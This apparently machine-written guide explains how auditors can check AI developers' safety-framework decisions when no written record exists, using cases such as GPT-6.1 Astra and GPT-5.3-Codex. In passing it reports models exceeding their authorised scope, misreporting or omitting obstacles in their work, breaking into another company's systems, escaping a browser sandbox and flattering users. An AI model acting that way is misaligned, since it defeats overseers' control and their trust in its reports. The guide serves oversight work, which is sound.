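# Auditing AI Safety-Evaluation Decisions That Left No Written Record

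## What is being audited, and why a written record may be missing

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states publicly which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when it finds them. The dangers are mostly catastrophic, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a framework by May 2025.

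The thresholds, conditions and procedures in a framework are its stated criteria. To apply them, the developer tests a model, compares the results with the criteria and makes an evaluation decision: to release the model, to let staff use it, to add safeguards before doing either, or to declare that it has not reached a threshold. An outside auditor may later want to know whether the criteria influenced that decision. The easiest evidence to use would be a deliberation record, a document written at the time that shows what the decision-makers considered and why they decided as they did. Sometimes the auditor cannot get one and has to work from interviews, digital traces, repeated tests and the pattern of other decisions.

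### Who takes an evaluation decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how test results lead to a release decision. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a "High" threshold, for models that significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that could open a new one. Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning levels set in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group also judges a second report, on safeguards. It then makes a recommendation. The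 chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which the board may reverse.

OpenAI calls the group's determination a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so the scores alone don't determine it. The leadership may also decide without the group. "The decision" is therefore a series of decisions by different people: whether the model is covered, whether it has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are enough, and whether to release it. An auditor may learn nothing about one of these decisions from a good record of the one before it.

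A recent case shows how little of the chain is visible from outside. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its flagship model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal's original story, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but did not identify them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the result, in which the new model gave up less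 readily on hard tasks but sometimes carried on without asking permission.

That is a fair amount of explanation, but it leaves out who decided and what standard they used. Jain's reasons concern how this model behaved, while the thresholds in the 2025 framework concern what a model can do. The framework mentions faithful instruction-following as one possible safeguard against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) and gives examples of how staff might test for it, but it sets no pass mark. The standard may have been in an internal document, or whoever decided may equally have relied on their judgement on the day.

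OpenAI may have a record that the public has not seen. In its 2025 framework, the company committed to documenting the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, so a record should exist if the question went to the group.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead of GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own safety documentation, which says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting of its own work was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The tests may well differ, and the fault may be much milder in the released model. But without knowing what bar OpenAI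 set, nobody outside the company can tell whether it applied the same one to both models.

Release is the most conspicuous evaluation decision, but there are others. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists among its precautions an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. Declaring that a model has reached a threshold is also a decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, sets out the two alternative conditions for the Critical cybersecurity threshold and the company's evidence that GPT-6 Astra meets them. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have met those flaws in training, staff built a new set of 20 recent ones, and during that test the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser. This is a proper statement of reasons,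 but it is not a deliberation record. The company wrote it for outside readers after reaching its conclusion, so it may not mention who disagreed or what other options were considered.

### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether the company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risks.

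The Critical finding for Astra shows why questions of compliance and adequacy should be kept separate. Under the 2025 text, once a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it paused certain training for two weeks after an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run under new safety requirements. Whether that sequence satisfied the clause depends on which version of the framework was in force, when the company concluded that Astra was Critical, and when it had specified the new standard. These are facts that a compliance reviewer can look for. Whether anyone should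 resume training such a model under any safeguards now available is a question of adequacy, which OpenAI's files could not settle.

The methods that follow check whether a company complied with its framework. A company can fully comply with a weak framework, and breaching a strict one does not always cause harm.

Compliance reviews are routine in finance, nuclear power and aviation, but the case for them at AI developers rests largely on analogy. Homewood and colleagues argue that reviews raise compliance, citing research from 2005, long before any safety framework existed, that employees perform better when they expect an audit. But they also warn that employees may censor themselves once they know a reviewer will read what they write.

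### Who must be audited, and what they must keep

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the most explicit duty. In its engrossed text, the form in which a bill leaves its first chamber, the act applies to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, such a developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer may impose security rules, such as allowing materials to be read only on the premises.

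The duties to keep records are much more limited. The section that creates the audit requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and to keep for five years whatever it blacks out of its published documents. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it deploys a model. The section does not require the developer to keep the underlying test data, write down the reasons for a decision or take minutes. Yet the auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements together with "its rationale", and must get that rationale some other way if nobody wrote it down.

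California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but not to hire an outside auditor. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Homewood and colleagues note that a draft of the code recommended that companies assess their own adherence. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document explaining how it meets both sets of rules. In it, the company states that it documents a justification for why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Such a document is useful to an auditor, but it records reasons, and someone who took no part in the decision can write those quickly afterward.

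By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had voluntarily committed to commissioning compliance reviews. In September 2026, Anthropic's leadership called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Anthropic also promised then to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present when people make decisions have less need of minutes, but these promises of access don't require anyone to keep a written record.

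### How a record comes to be missing

The causes are mostly dull, and any office would recognise them. (None of what follows is a finding about a particular AI developer.)

Colleagues who have all read the same results may reach a decision on a call, each assuming that someone else will write it up. This is more likely when they are in a hurry. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, under which the group's chair coordinates with the leadership for an immediate response. Mint reports that OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised an alarm. A decision made that quickly is likely to leave chat messages and log entries, but perhaps no memo. An automatic deletion setting may then erase the chat messages.

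Legal risk is another reason a written record may be missing. A note in which an engineer doubts that a model is safe could help a plaintiff, so cautious staff learn to raise such doubts by telephone. The Illinois act could make them more cautious, because it bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and an awkward internal note could help prove a violation. But the act also gives developers a reason to keep notes. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and good faith is easier to show with notes from the time.

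Often no one had a duty to write the decision down. OpenAI's 2025 undertaking covers the advisory group's reasoning. It does not clearly cover the chief executive's reasons for accepting or rejecting the group's advice, or decisions the leadership makes without the group. The company also promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not for decisions against deploying. The judgement that a model needs no review leaves the least trace. The framework applies to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so someone has to judge whether a given update meets that description. If they treat the gain as ordinary, no Capabilities Report follows, and a year later an auditor cannot tell from the absence of a report whether they judged carefully or never thought about it.

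An auditor who asks for a record and receives nothing should therefore find out which of four things has happened, because they call for different responses.

- The record never existed. The auditor has to reconstruct the decision from other evidence. If the framework promised documentation, its absence is itself a breach, whatever the merits of the decision.
- Someone destroyed it. Then the date matters, and so does the reason: a routine deletion after ninety days means little, while a deletion in the week after the auditor's letter arrived means a good deal.
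- The company has it and is withholding it, for instance because a lawyer took part in the discussion and the company claims legal privilege. This is a dispute about access, and the auditor should not report it as a gap in the record.
- The company has never published it. This is the ordinary condition of internal papers, and often a request is enough. OpenAI's employees, for example, may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

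Outsiders who comment on a case like GPT-6.1 Astra can seldom tell these apart, but an auditor inside the company sometimes can, and should try before starting any reconstruction.

### Consistency, consideration and reliance

"Did they apply the criteria?" covers three questions, each requiring different evidence. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's framework bars staff from using any model that solves 50% or more of 40 test tasks. A new model solves 18, or 45%. The managers clear it for staff use on a call, and nobody takes minutes.

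A decision is consistent if the stated criteria allowed it, given the results available at the time. This one was consistent because the threshold is 20 tasks and the model solved 18. The auditor needs only the framework and the score to check this.

Consideration means that the decision-makers had the criteria and the results in front of them and discussed them before deciding. The score cannot show whether this happened. The managers may have gone through the 18 tasks one by one, or spent the call on the launch date and been told at the end that the tests were fine.

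Relying on the criteria means that different results would have led to a different decision. Would the managers have kept the model from their staff if it had solved 23 tasks?

Consistency, consideration and reliance can each occur without the others. Managers who never looked at the score can still make a consistent decision by luck. They can discuss the criteria at length and then decide on commercial grounds that happen to favor the same decision, which is consideration without reliance. If an automatic gate locks out any model above the limit, the decision relies on the criterion even though nobody discusses it. People can also sincerely rely on a criterion they have misread and reach a decision that it forbids.

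What a compliance review must establish depends on the framework's wording. It must always establish consistency. It must also establish consideration if the framework prescribes a procedure, as OpenAI's does when it requires a report to go to the advisory group for review. Frameworks rarely require reliance explicitly. OpenAI's leadership makes decisions "informed by" the group's recommendations, so it is free to depart from them. But reliance is probably what most outsiders mean when they ask whether a framework binds the company that wrote it. It is also the hardest of the three to show, even with minutes, because it depends on what people would have done if they had received a different result.

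## Turning written criteria into claims an auditor can test

Many sentences in a safety framework are too general to check. Before gathering evidence, an auditor rewrites each relevant sentence as a claim, meaning a statement about one decision that particular facts could disprove. "The company takes cyber risk seriously" is too general to be a claim, but "The advisory group received the test report before the release" is specific enough because a delivery date after the release would disprove it.

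### From a framework to a list of claims

Companies revise their frameworks, so the auditor first identifies the version in force on the day of the decision. The auditor also records when the company adopted that version, in case it changed a criterion shortly before deciding. It may also be unclear which document applies. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She describes how Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's law while keeping its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A decision could breach the voluntary policy and comply with the legal document, so the auditor has to identify the source document for each claim.

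The auditor next separates the conditions, because a single framework entry may contain several. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with High cyber capability needs strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. These are three separate claims, since a company could satisfy two and breach the third.

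Even if a rule contains an exact number, the condition also includes which models the rule covers. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. An auditor would look for that exception in the framework's text as it stood on the release date.

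Each claim also needs to name a decision-maker. An auditor cannot test "OpenAI considered the results" without first settling whose consideration counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. If a framework names nobody, the auditor has to find out who could in practice have stopped the decision, and should record the omission.

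The auditor then lists the inputs someone would have needed to apply each condition, such as the score, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model tested. Finally, before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what would count as a breach, because someone who already knows the score can usually find a reading of the criterion that suits it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although Gallagher notes that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls because of it. An auditor who hopes to keep the company as a client also faces some pressure. A dated list of what would count as a breach, agreed before anyone opens the files, makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the criterion later.

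### Three ways to make a framework measurable

Homewood and colleagues set out three options for assessing compliance, and missing documents cause different trouble for each.

The simplest method is to grade every commitment as the company wrote it, either pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and noncompliant. This takes little work, and outsiders can match each grade to a sentence in the framework. An auditor can also apply it to a decision made long ago. But the grade depends on how the auditor reads the sentence. When documents are missing, the auditor lacks the best evidence of how the company read it at the time, and has to supply an interpretation and defend it.

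A second option is to translate the framework into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, sets an objective for each commitment and lists the controls that serve it. The reviewer then tests a random selection, with a yes or no answer for each control. In a mock example from the paper, the objective is to keep a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after deployment, and the controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threat model every quarter.

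An auditor must test an unrecorded decision against controls that the company adopted before making it. If the auditor decides afterwards that two managers should have signed, the missing signatures show only that the company did not do something it had never promised to do. Some existing controls are also easier than others to confirm without paperwork. An access lock leaves settings and logs that the auditor can check, but a control that consists of writing a memo is hard to confirm if nobody can find the memo.

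The third option is to translate the framework into processes and grade their maturity on five levels. At the lowest level, the company has no formal process. At the middle level, the usual target, the process is fully defined and staff follow it consistently. Even the second level expects a documented process, so managers who carefully apply the criteria to every decision but never write the procedure down would stay at the lowest level. A good grade also proves little about a single decision, because a company with a mature process may have skipped it for that decision.

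Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages, which range from assessing compliance with the framework as written to testing a comprehensive set of controls. None includes maturity grading. Control testing and maturity grading both come from other fields. Control testing is common in finance and technology, and AI companies already use it for other purposes, while maturity grading comes largely from software development. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance for reviewing compliance with safety frameworks. For a single past decision, the framework's own wording is the safest basis for finding a breach, and any controls that existed at the time can serve as evidence of what people did.

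### The 18-task case in full

Suppose that, in addition to its 50% limit on the 40 test tasks, the hypothetical laboratory requires its research managers to review a model's results before staff begin to use it. On the call without minutes, the managers clear the model that solved 18 tasks, and staff get access the next morning.

| | Claim | Facts that would refute it | Facts that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
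| Consistency | According to the results available at the time of the call, the model given to staff had solved fewer than 20 of the 40 tasks. | An earlier run of the same model in which it solved 20 or more; a lower limit in the version of the framework then in force. | A score of 23 in a run made a month later. |
| Consideration | The managers had the score and the limit before them and discussed both before clearing the model. | The test finished after the call; a recording of the whole discussion in which nobody mentions the test. | The lack of minutes; one manager's failure to remember the discussion. |
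| Reliance | If the model had solved 20 or more tasks, the managers would not have cleared it. | An instruction from the managers, which they never withdrew, to give staff access whatever the score. | The managers' wish to start using the model quickly. |

The consistency claim depends on how the laboratory counts successes. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model. Otherwise a model could appear less capable than it is because it declined to answer. If the hypothetical model refused two of the tasks it failed, OpenAI's rule would raise its score to 20, which would bar it from staff use.

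Tests that don't run raise a similar problem. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one cybersecurity benchmark because of technical difficulties. If five of the laboratory's 40 tasks had never run, its model would have solved 51% of the 35 that ran but only 45% of the full set. The framework's reference to 40 tasks favours the lower figure, but an auditor should use the laboratory's testing instructions to decide which total applies before looking at the logs.

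Refuting the consistency claim would establish a breach. So would refuting the consideration claim, because this framework requires the managers to review the results. Refuting the reliance claim would not by itself establish a breach, since neither rule governs the managers' motives, but readers of the audit would want to know. Reliance is hard to confirm here because the model scored below the limit, so the managers never had to choose between following the rule and clearing the model. If they had cleared an earlier model that scored above the limit, that would be strong evidence against reliance, but they might have become stricter since.

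### One clause, two readings: GPT-5.3-Codex

Real criteria are rarely as clear as "50% of 40 tasks". OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. If so, it may also have broken California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that it believed the model lacked this ability.

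Parts of the framework support each side. The column of OpenAI's table that lists required safeguards does not mention autonomy, but the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the associated risk. An appendix lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards suffice. This suggests that OpenAI had to prove the model lacked autonomy, rather than assume it and skip the requirement.

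The literal reading is the stronger one, though two points favour OpenAI. The safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, and a separate passage on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards. At least one outsider read the text literally before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, though it adds "probably". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI calls it ambiguous and has promised to make its intended meaning more explicit.

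An auditor should write a claim for each reading. On the literal reading, the claim is that OpenAI had adequate misalignment safeguards when it deployed the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI's system card contains evidence against this, since it concedes that the company's internal monitoring, which does not run in real time, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. But the auditor would still have to find out how many staff used the model, since the framework doesn't define "large-scale", and whether OpenAI had argued on other grounds that its safeguards were adequate. Any breach would come from the internal use of the model, which may have begun before the public release.

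On OpenAI's reading, the claim is that the company concluded before deployment that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests supported this conclusion and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. The group's papers should show whether it did so before deployment. It is harder to establish whether the conclusion was correct, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. Its own cyber exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

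Another claim to test is that OpenAI already understood the clause this way before it saw the model's results. In the system card, OpenAI writes only that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A draft or internal guide from 2025 that included the autonomy condition would support this claim. If the condition first appeared in the weeks before the release, it would look as though someone had fitted the reading to the model.

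No regulator has publicly settled the point. Nolan reports that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (July 2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### Wording that almost any decision satisfies

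Other clauses have only one plausible reading, but that reading leaves the company free to do nearly anything. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. They assessed the companies' frameworks, not their conduct, but concluded that such vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

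The auditor can often separate the discretionary part of a clause from the rest. OpenAI's advisory group may use "holistic judgment", so a surprising verdict from it is not a breach. But the auditor can test whether the automated tests were run first and whether the group was given the results, and each of these claims has a date and a responsible person.

Some cases clearly meet even a vaguely worded criterion. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Although "material" has no exact threshold, it would be hard to exclude a score more than twice as high. Google first replied that Deep Think ran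 on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out additional evaluations. An auditor could therefore check whether staff completed the additional evaluations before the launch and whether those evaluations covered the risks named in the framework.

Some sentences only grant permission. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic cannot breach this statement, whether or not it consults experts. The auditor should leave the statement out of the compliance grade and recommend that the company specify when it will consult them.

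OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows what an auditor can still test when no criterion covers the problem. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

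That account does not show that OpenAI breached a stated criterion. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its Preparedness Framework does not track sycophancy as a risk. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company mentions no release condition based on it. An auditor who treated the Model Spec as a release criterion would therefore be applying a rule that OpenAI had not stated.

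The account supports claims about consideration and reliance. It implies that the testers' unease reached whoever made the decision, which would be false if their comments had stayed within the testing team. It also attributes the decision to the positive response from users. The account is more believable than a defence would be because OpenAI admits an error in it. But OpenAI wrote it after a public failure, and "we decided" does not identify anyone an auditor could interview.

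OpenAI then promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch and to block launches on qualitative signals even when user tests look good. It did not say how many uneasy testers would be enough to block a launch, so that decision remains discretionary. An auditor can test the promise of explicit approval for later launches by asking who gave the approval, when, and which testers' comments they had seen. The auditor cannot hold the April decision to that promise, because the decision was made first.

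### Criteria that no evidence could settle

Sometimes an auditor can correctly record that compliance with a criterion "cannot be determined" before requesting any files. One way to check is to imagine having perfect evidence, including a recording of every meeting. If two competent auditors could still disagree about whether the company had complied, the problem is the criterion, and further searching will not solve it.

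A promise to keep risk "acceptable" fails this check if the company never defines the word. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. A criterion also fails if it depends on something nobody can yet measure. OpenAI read its cyber clause as making the need for safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, for which the company had no robust test. If a criterion has two defensible readings and no earlier document shows which was meant, the auditor can still report what follows under each.

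An auditor should apply the finding "cannot be determined" only to the claim that needs it. It may be impossible to determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but an auditor with access can determine whether the advisory group addressed the question before deployment. When the criterion is clear and only the evidence is missing, as with the hypothetical laboratory's limit of 20 tasks and its missing minutes, the auditor should look for other evidence before making this finding.

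An auditor who uses the finding too readily rewards companies for vague drafting. The Midas Project argued that, even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before releasing the model. The auditor should therefore quote the defective sentence in the audit report and ask the company to rewrite it before the next decision that depends on it.

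## How to interview the people who made the decision

When a criterion is clear but nobody took minutes, the next step is to ask the people who were there. Auditors call this inquiry. They do not base a conclusion on inquiry alone, but a good interview can establish who took part, what they had seen, and which records might exist after all.

Homewood and colleagues list three kinds of interview a reviewer could hold at an AI company: with senior executives about governance, with the employees who run a particular process, and with other staff about how that process works from day to day. Reviewers have little practice to learn from. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that independent checks on AI developers yet covered compliance with safety frameworks. The techniques below come from police work,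 firefighting, and research on managers and governments, and none of the experiments behind them took place in an AI company.

### Whom to interview, and in what order

The list of interviewees starts with everyone who could have stopped the decision, whether or not they objected. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner, 2022) describes a Princeton University programme that reconstructs how governments in poorer countries carried out reforms. Its researchers interview the decision-makers, their deputies, the people they dealt with and their critics. For a decision to clear a model, that means the managers, the staff who ran the tests, anyone who argued for delay, and people who have since left.

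The testers know which version of the model they tested, how many runs there were and when they sent the score, but they usually don't know what the managers did with it. Someone who wanted a delay may remember an objection that the managers have forgotten, or may remember their own objection as clearer than it was. Former employees no longer have to fear their boss, but they may have a grievance. A confidentiality agreement may also still bind them, so the company should release them from it in writing for the audit. If the managers claim to have consulted an outside expert, the auditor should ask the expert.

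The auditor should take interviewees' names from calendar invitations, organisation charts and test logs, because a company that chooses the interviewees has little reason to include anyone who complained. It also helps to ask each interviewee to name the person who was most worried about the model.

There is a good case for interviewing the testers first and the most senior manager last, because the auditor then knows which results existed before asking the managers how they interpreted them. But the managers may hear about the earlier interviews and have time to discuss their answers with each other. One solution is to have each manager write down what they remember on the day the audit begins, before any interviews. Psychologists have tested a similar written form that witnesses complete by themselves, and it typically produces more correct details but also more incorrect ones. The auditor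 can then interview the testers and the managers consecutively, in that order, on a single day.

The auditor should interview each person separately. Two managers in the same room will tend to settle on one account, and a junior tester may say little in front of the person who decides on promotions. If the company insists that a lawyer attend, the auditor should ask for a different lawyer for each manager, so that nobody carries the questions from one interview to the next. The auditor can't stop colleagues from talking to each other, but can ask each person at the start whom they have discussed the decision with and what they have reread, including any summary that a chatbot wrote for them.

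The interviews should also happen soon. In their two fuller packages, Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every twelve months. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major new models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a manager interviewed at an annual review may have cleared three more models since the one in question, and may mix them up. Starting the audit when someone notices the missing record would avoid some of this confusion.

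Some people on the list were better placed to know than others. Widner suggests asking how much time the person spent on the matter, how it compared with everything else they were dealing with, and how they learned the reasons for the decision. Someone who joined late may have heard those reasons only from colleagues, so their account usually deserves less weight. But she notes that a latecomer may also have no reputation at stake and see the matter more clearly. She finds a statement more believable if it goes against the speaker's own interest, as when a manager admits that nobody opened the test report.

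### Getting a full account: the cognitive interview

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman, two American psychologists, developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help police officers question witnesses. It rests on the idea that people remember more when they return in their minds to the setting of an event, and that a memory they cannot reach by one route may be reachable by another. The interviewer usually proceeds as follows:

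1. Put the person at ease, explain that they will do most of the talking, and ask them not to guess.
2. Ask them to picture the setting: where they were, what they could see and hear, what they were thinking and feeling.
3. Ask them to report everything, including details that seem trivial or incomplete, and do not interrupt.
4. Ask about the details they mentioned, with open questions first and narrow ones afterwards.
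5. Ask them to go through the event again in a different order, for instance backwards from the end, or from another person's position.
6. Read back a summary, let them correct it, and tell them how to get in touch if they remember more.

A video call offers fewer distinctive memory cues than a street robbery, since the managers may have taken six calls that day from the same chair. Better cues are details that set this call apart, such as who joined late, what document was on the screen, or what each manager did straight afterwards. An auditor might also leave out the change of position in the fifth step, because asking a manager to imagine what a colleague saw is likely to produce guesses about what the colleague thought.

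The evidence for the cognitive interview is strong by the standards of psychology. An early meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) covered 42 studies and nearly 2,500 interviewees. People given a cognitive interview recalled many more correct details than people given an ordinary one (a difference of 0.87 standard deviations), with a much smaller increase in errors (0.28). About 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from ordinary ones. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010), a later meta-analysis covering 25 years of research, also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors, with no increase in invented details. The gains held for shortened and modified versions, and older adults benefited more than younger ones.

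So the technique gives an auditor more material of about the same quality. If a manager reports 40 details about the call and the laboratory figures apply, about six will be wrong, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the interview which ones. The technique may also work less well in an audit, because in the few studies that used it in repeated interviews, the first interview took place within two days of the event, and an auditor may arrive months later. The witnesses in this research also mostly described what they had seen. The technique should therefore help an auditor find out what happened on the call, which bears on consideration, but it should help much less with finding out why the managers decided as they did.

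### Finding the points of decision: the critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. They wanted to learn what experienced people notice and know but rarely put into words. The interviewer goes through a single incident several times, in more depth each time.

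First, the person chooses an incident in which their judgement made a difference and recounts it from beginning to end. In an audit, the person doesn't need to choose, because the incident is the decision being audited. On the second pass, the interviewer and the person draw up a timeline and mark every point at which someone could have acted differently. On the third, the interviewer asks what the person knew and noticed at each of those points, what they were trying to achieve, what other options they saw, and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what the person would have done if one fact had been different, or what mistake a beginner might have made.

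The timeline is the most useful part for an audit because it reveals choices that nobody regarded as decisions. In the 18-task case, recording refusals as failures could have determined whether the model passed. The tester who chose to do that would probably call it bookkeeping, so an auditor who asked only about the pass/fail decision would not hear about it.

The "what if" questions directly address reliance, but the comparison with firefighting is weaker here. Klein's commanders were explaining a skill and had little reason to defend themselves, while a manager under audit knows which answer the auditor hopes to hear.

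Research on company managers comes closer to the auditor's situation. *Retrospective reports of strategic-level managers* (Huber and Power, 1985) reviews common sources of inaccuracy in managers' accounts of past decisions and offers guidelines for reducing them. The auditor should find the people with the most direct knowledge, question more than one of them, ask what happened before asking for opinions about it, and keep each question to a single point. It also helps to explain how much detail is wanted, since busy people tend to give short answers. Widner reports that interviewees often wonder why anyone would care what they did, and that they become more forthcoming when asked to help someone in a similar job learn from their experience. An auditor can truthfully say that the findings may help the next team, but must also say that the interview is part of an audit.

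Widner recommends writing a short sketch before each conversation. It covers what probably happened, what else could explain the outcome, what part the interviewee played and how that might affect their account, and what the documents already show. The auditor may then hear only what fits the sketch. Widner gives the example of mayors who had invested in services for young children. When asked why the programme mattered to them, some said they hoped to reduce violence in their neighbourhoods and others said they wanted to reduce inequality. An interviewer might have assumed instead that they wanted to prepare children for school. An auditor who asks the same open question of a manager who cleared a model might learn that the reason was something unexpected, such as a customer's deadline.

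### What to hold back until the free account is over

An auditor often has some evidence before the interviews begin, such as a test log or a calendar entry. If the auditor shows it at the start to be fair or to save time, the interviewee learns what their account has to fit.

Psychologists in Sweden tested the alternative in an experiment published in 2006. They sent 82 mock suspects to a shop. Some stole money from a briefcase, and the others had to touch the same briefcase during an innocent errand, so the evidence against both groups was true. Each of 82 police trainees read a short case file, questioned one suspect, and judged whether the suspect was lying. Half of the trainees had taken a course of about three hours, which taught them to begin with a free account, then ask specific questions about matters the evidence covered, and disclose the evidence only at the end. The other half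 questioned the suspects however they liked.

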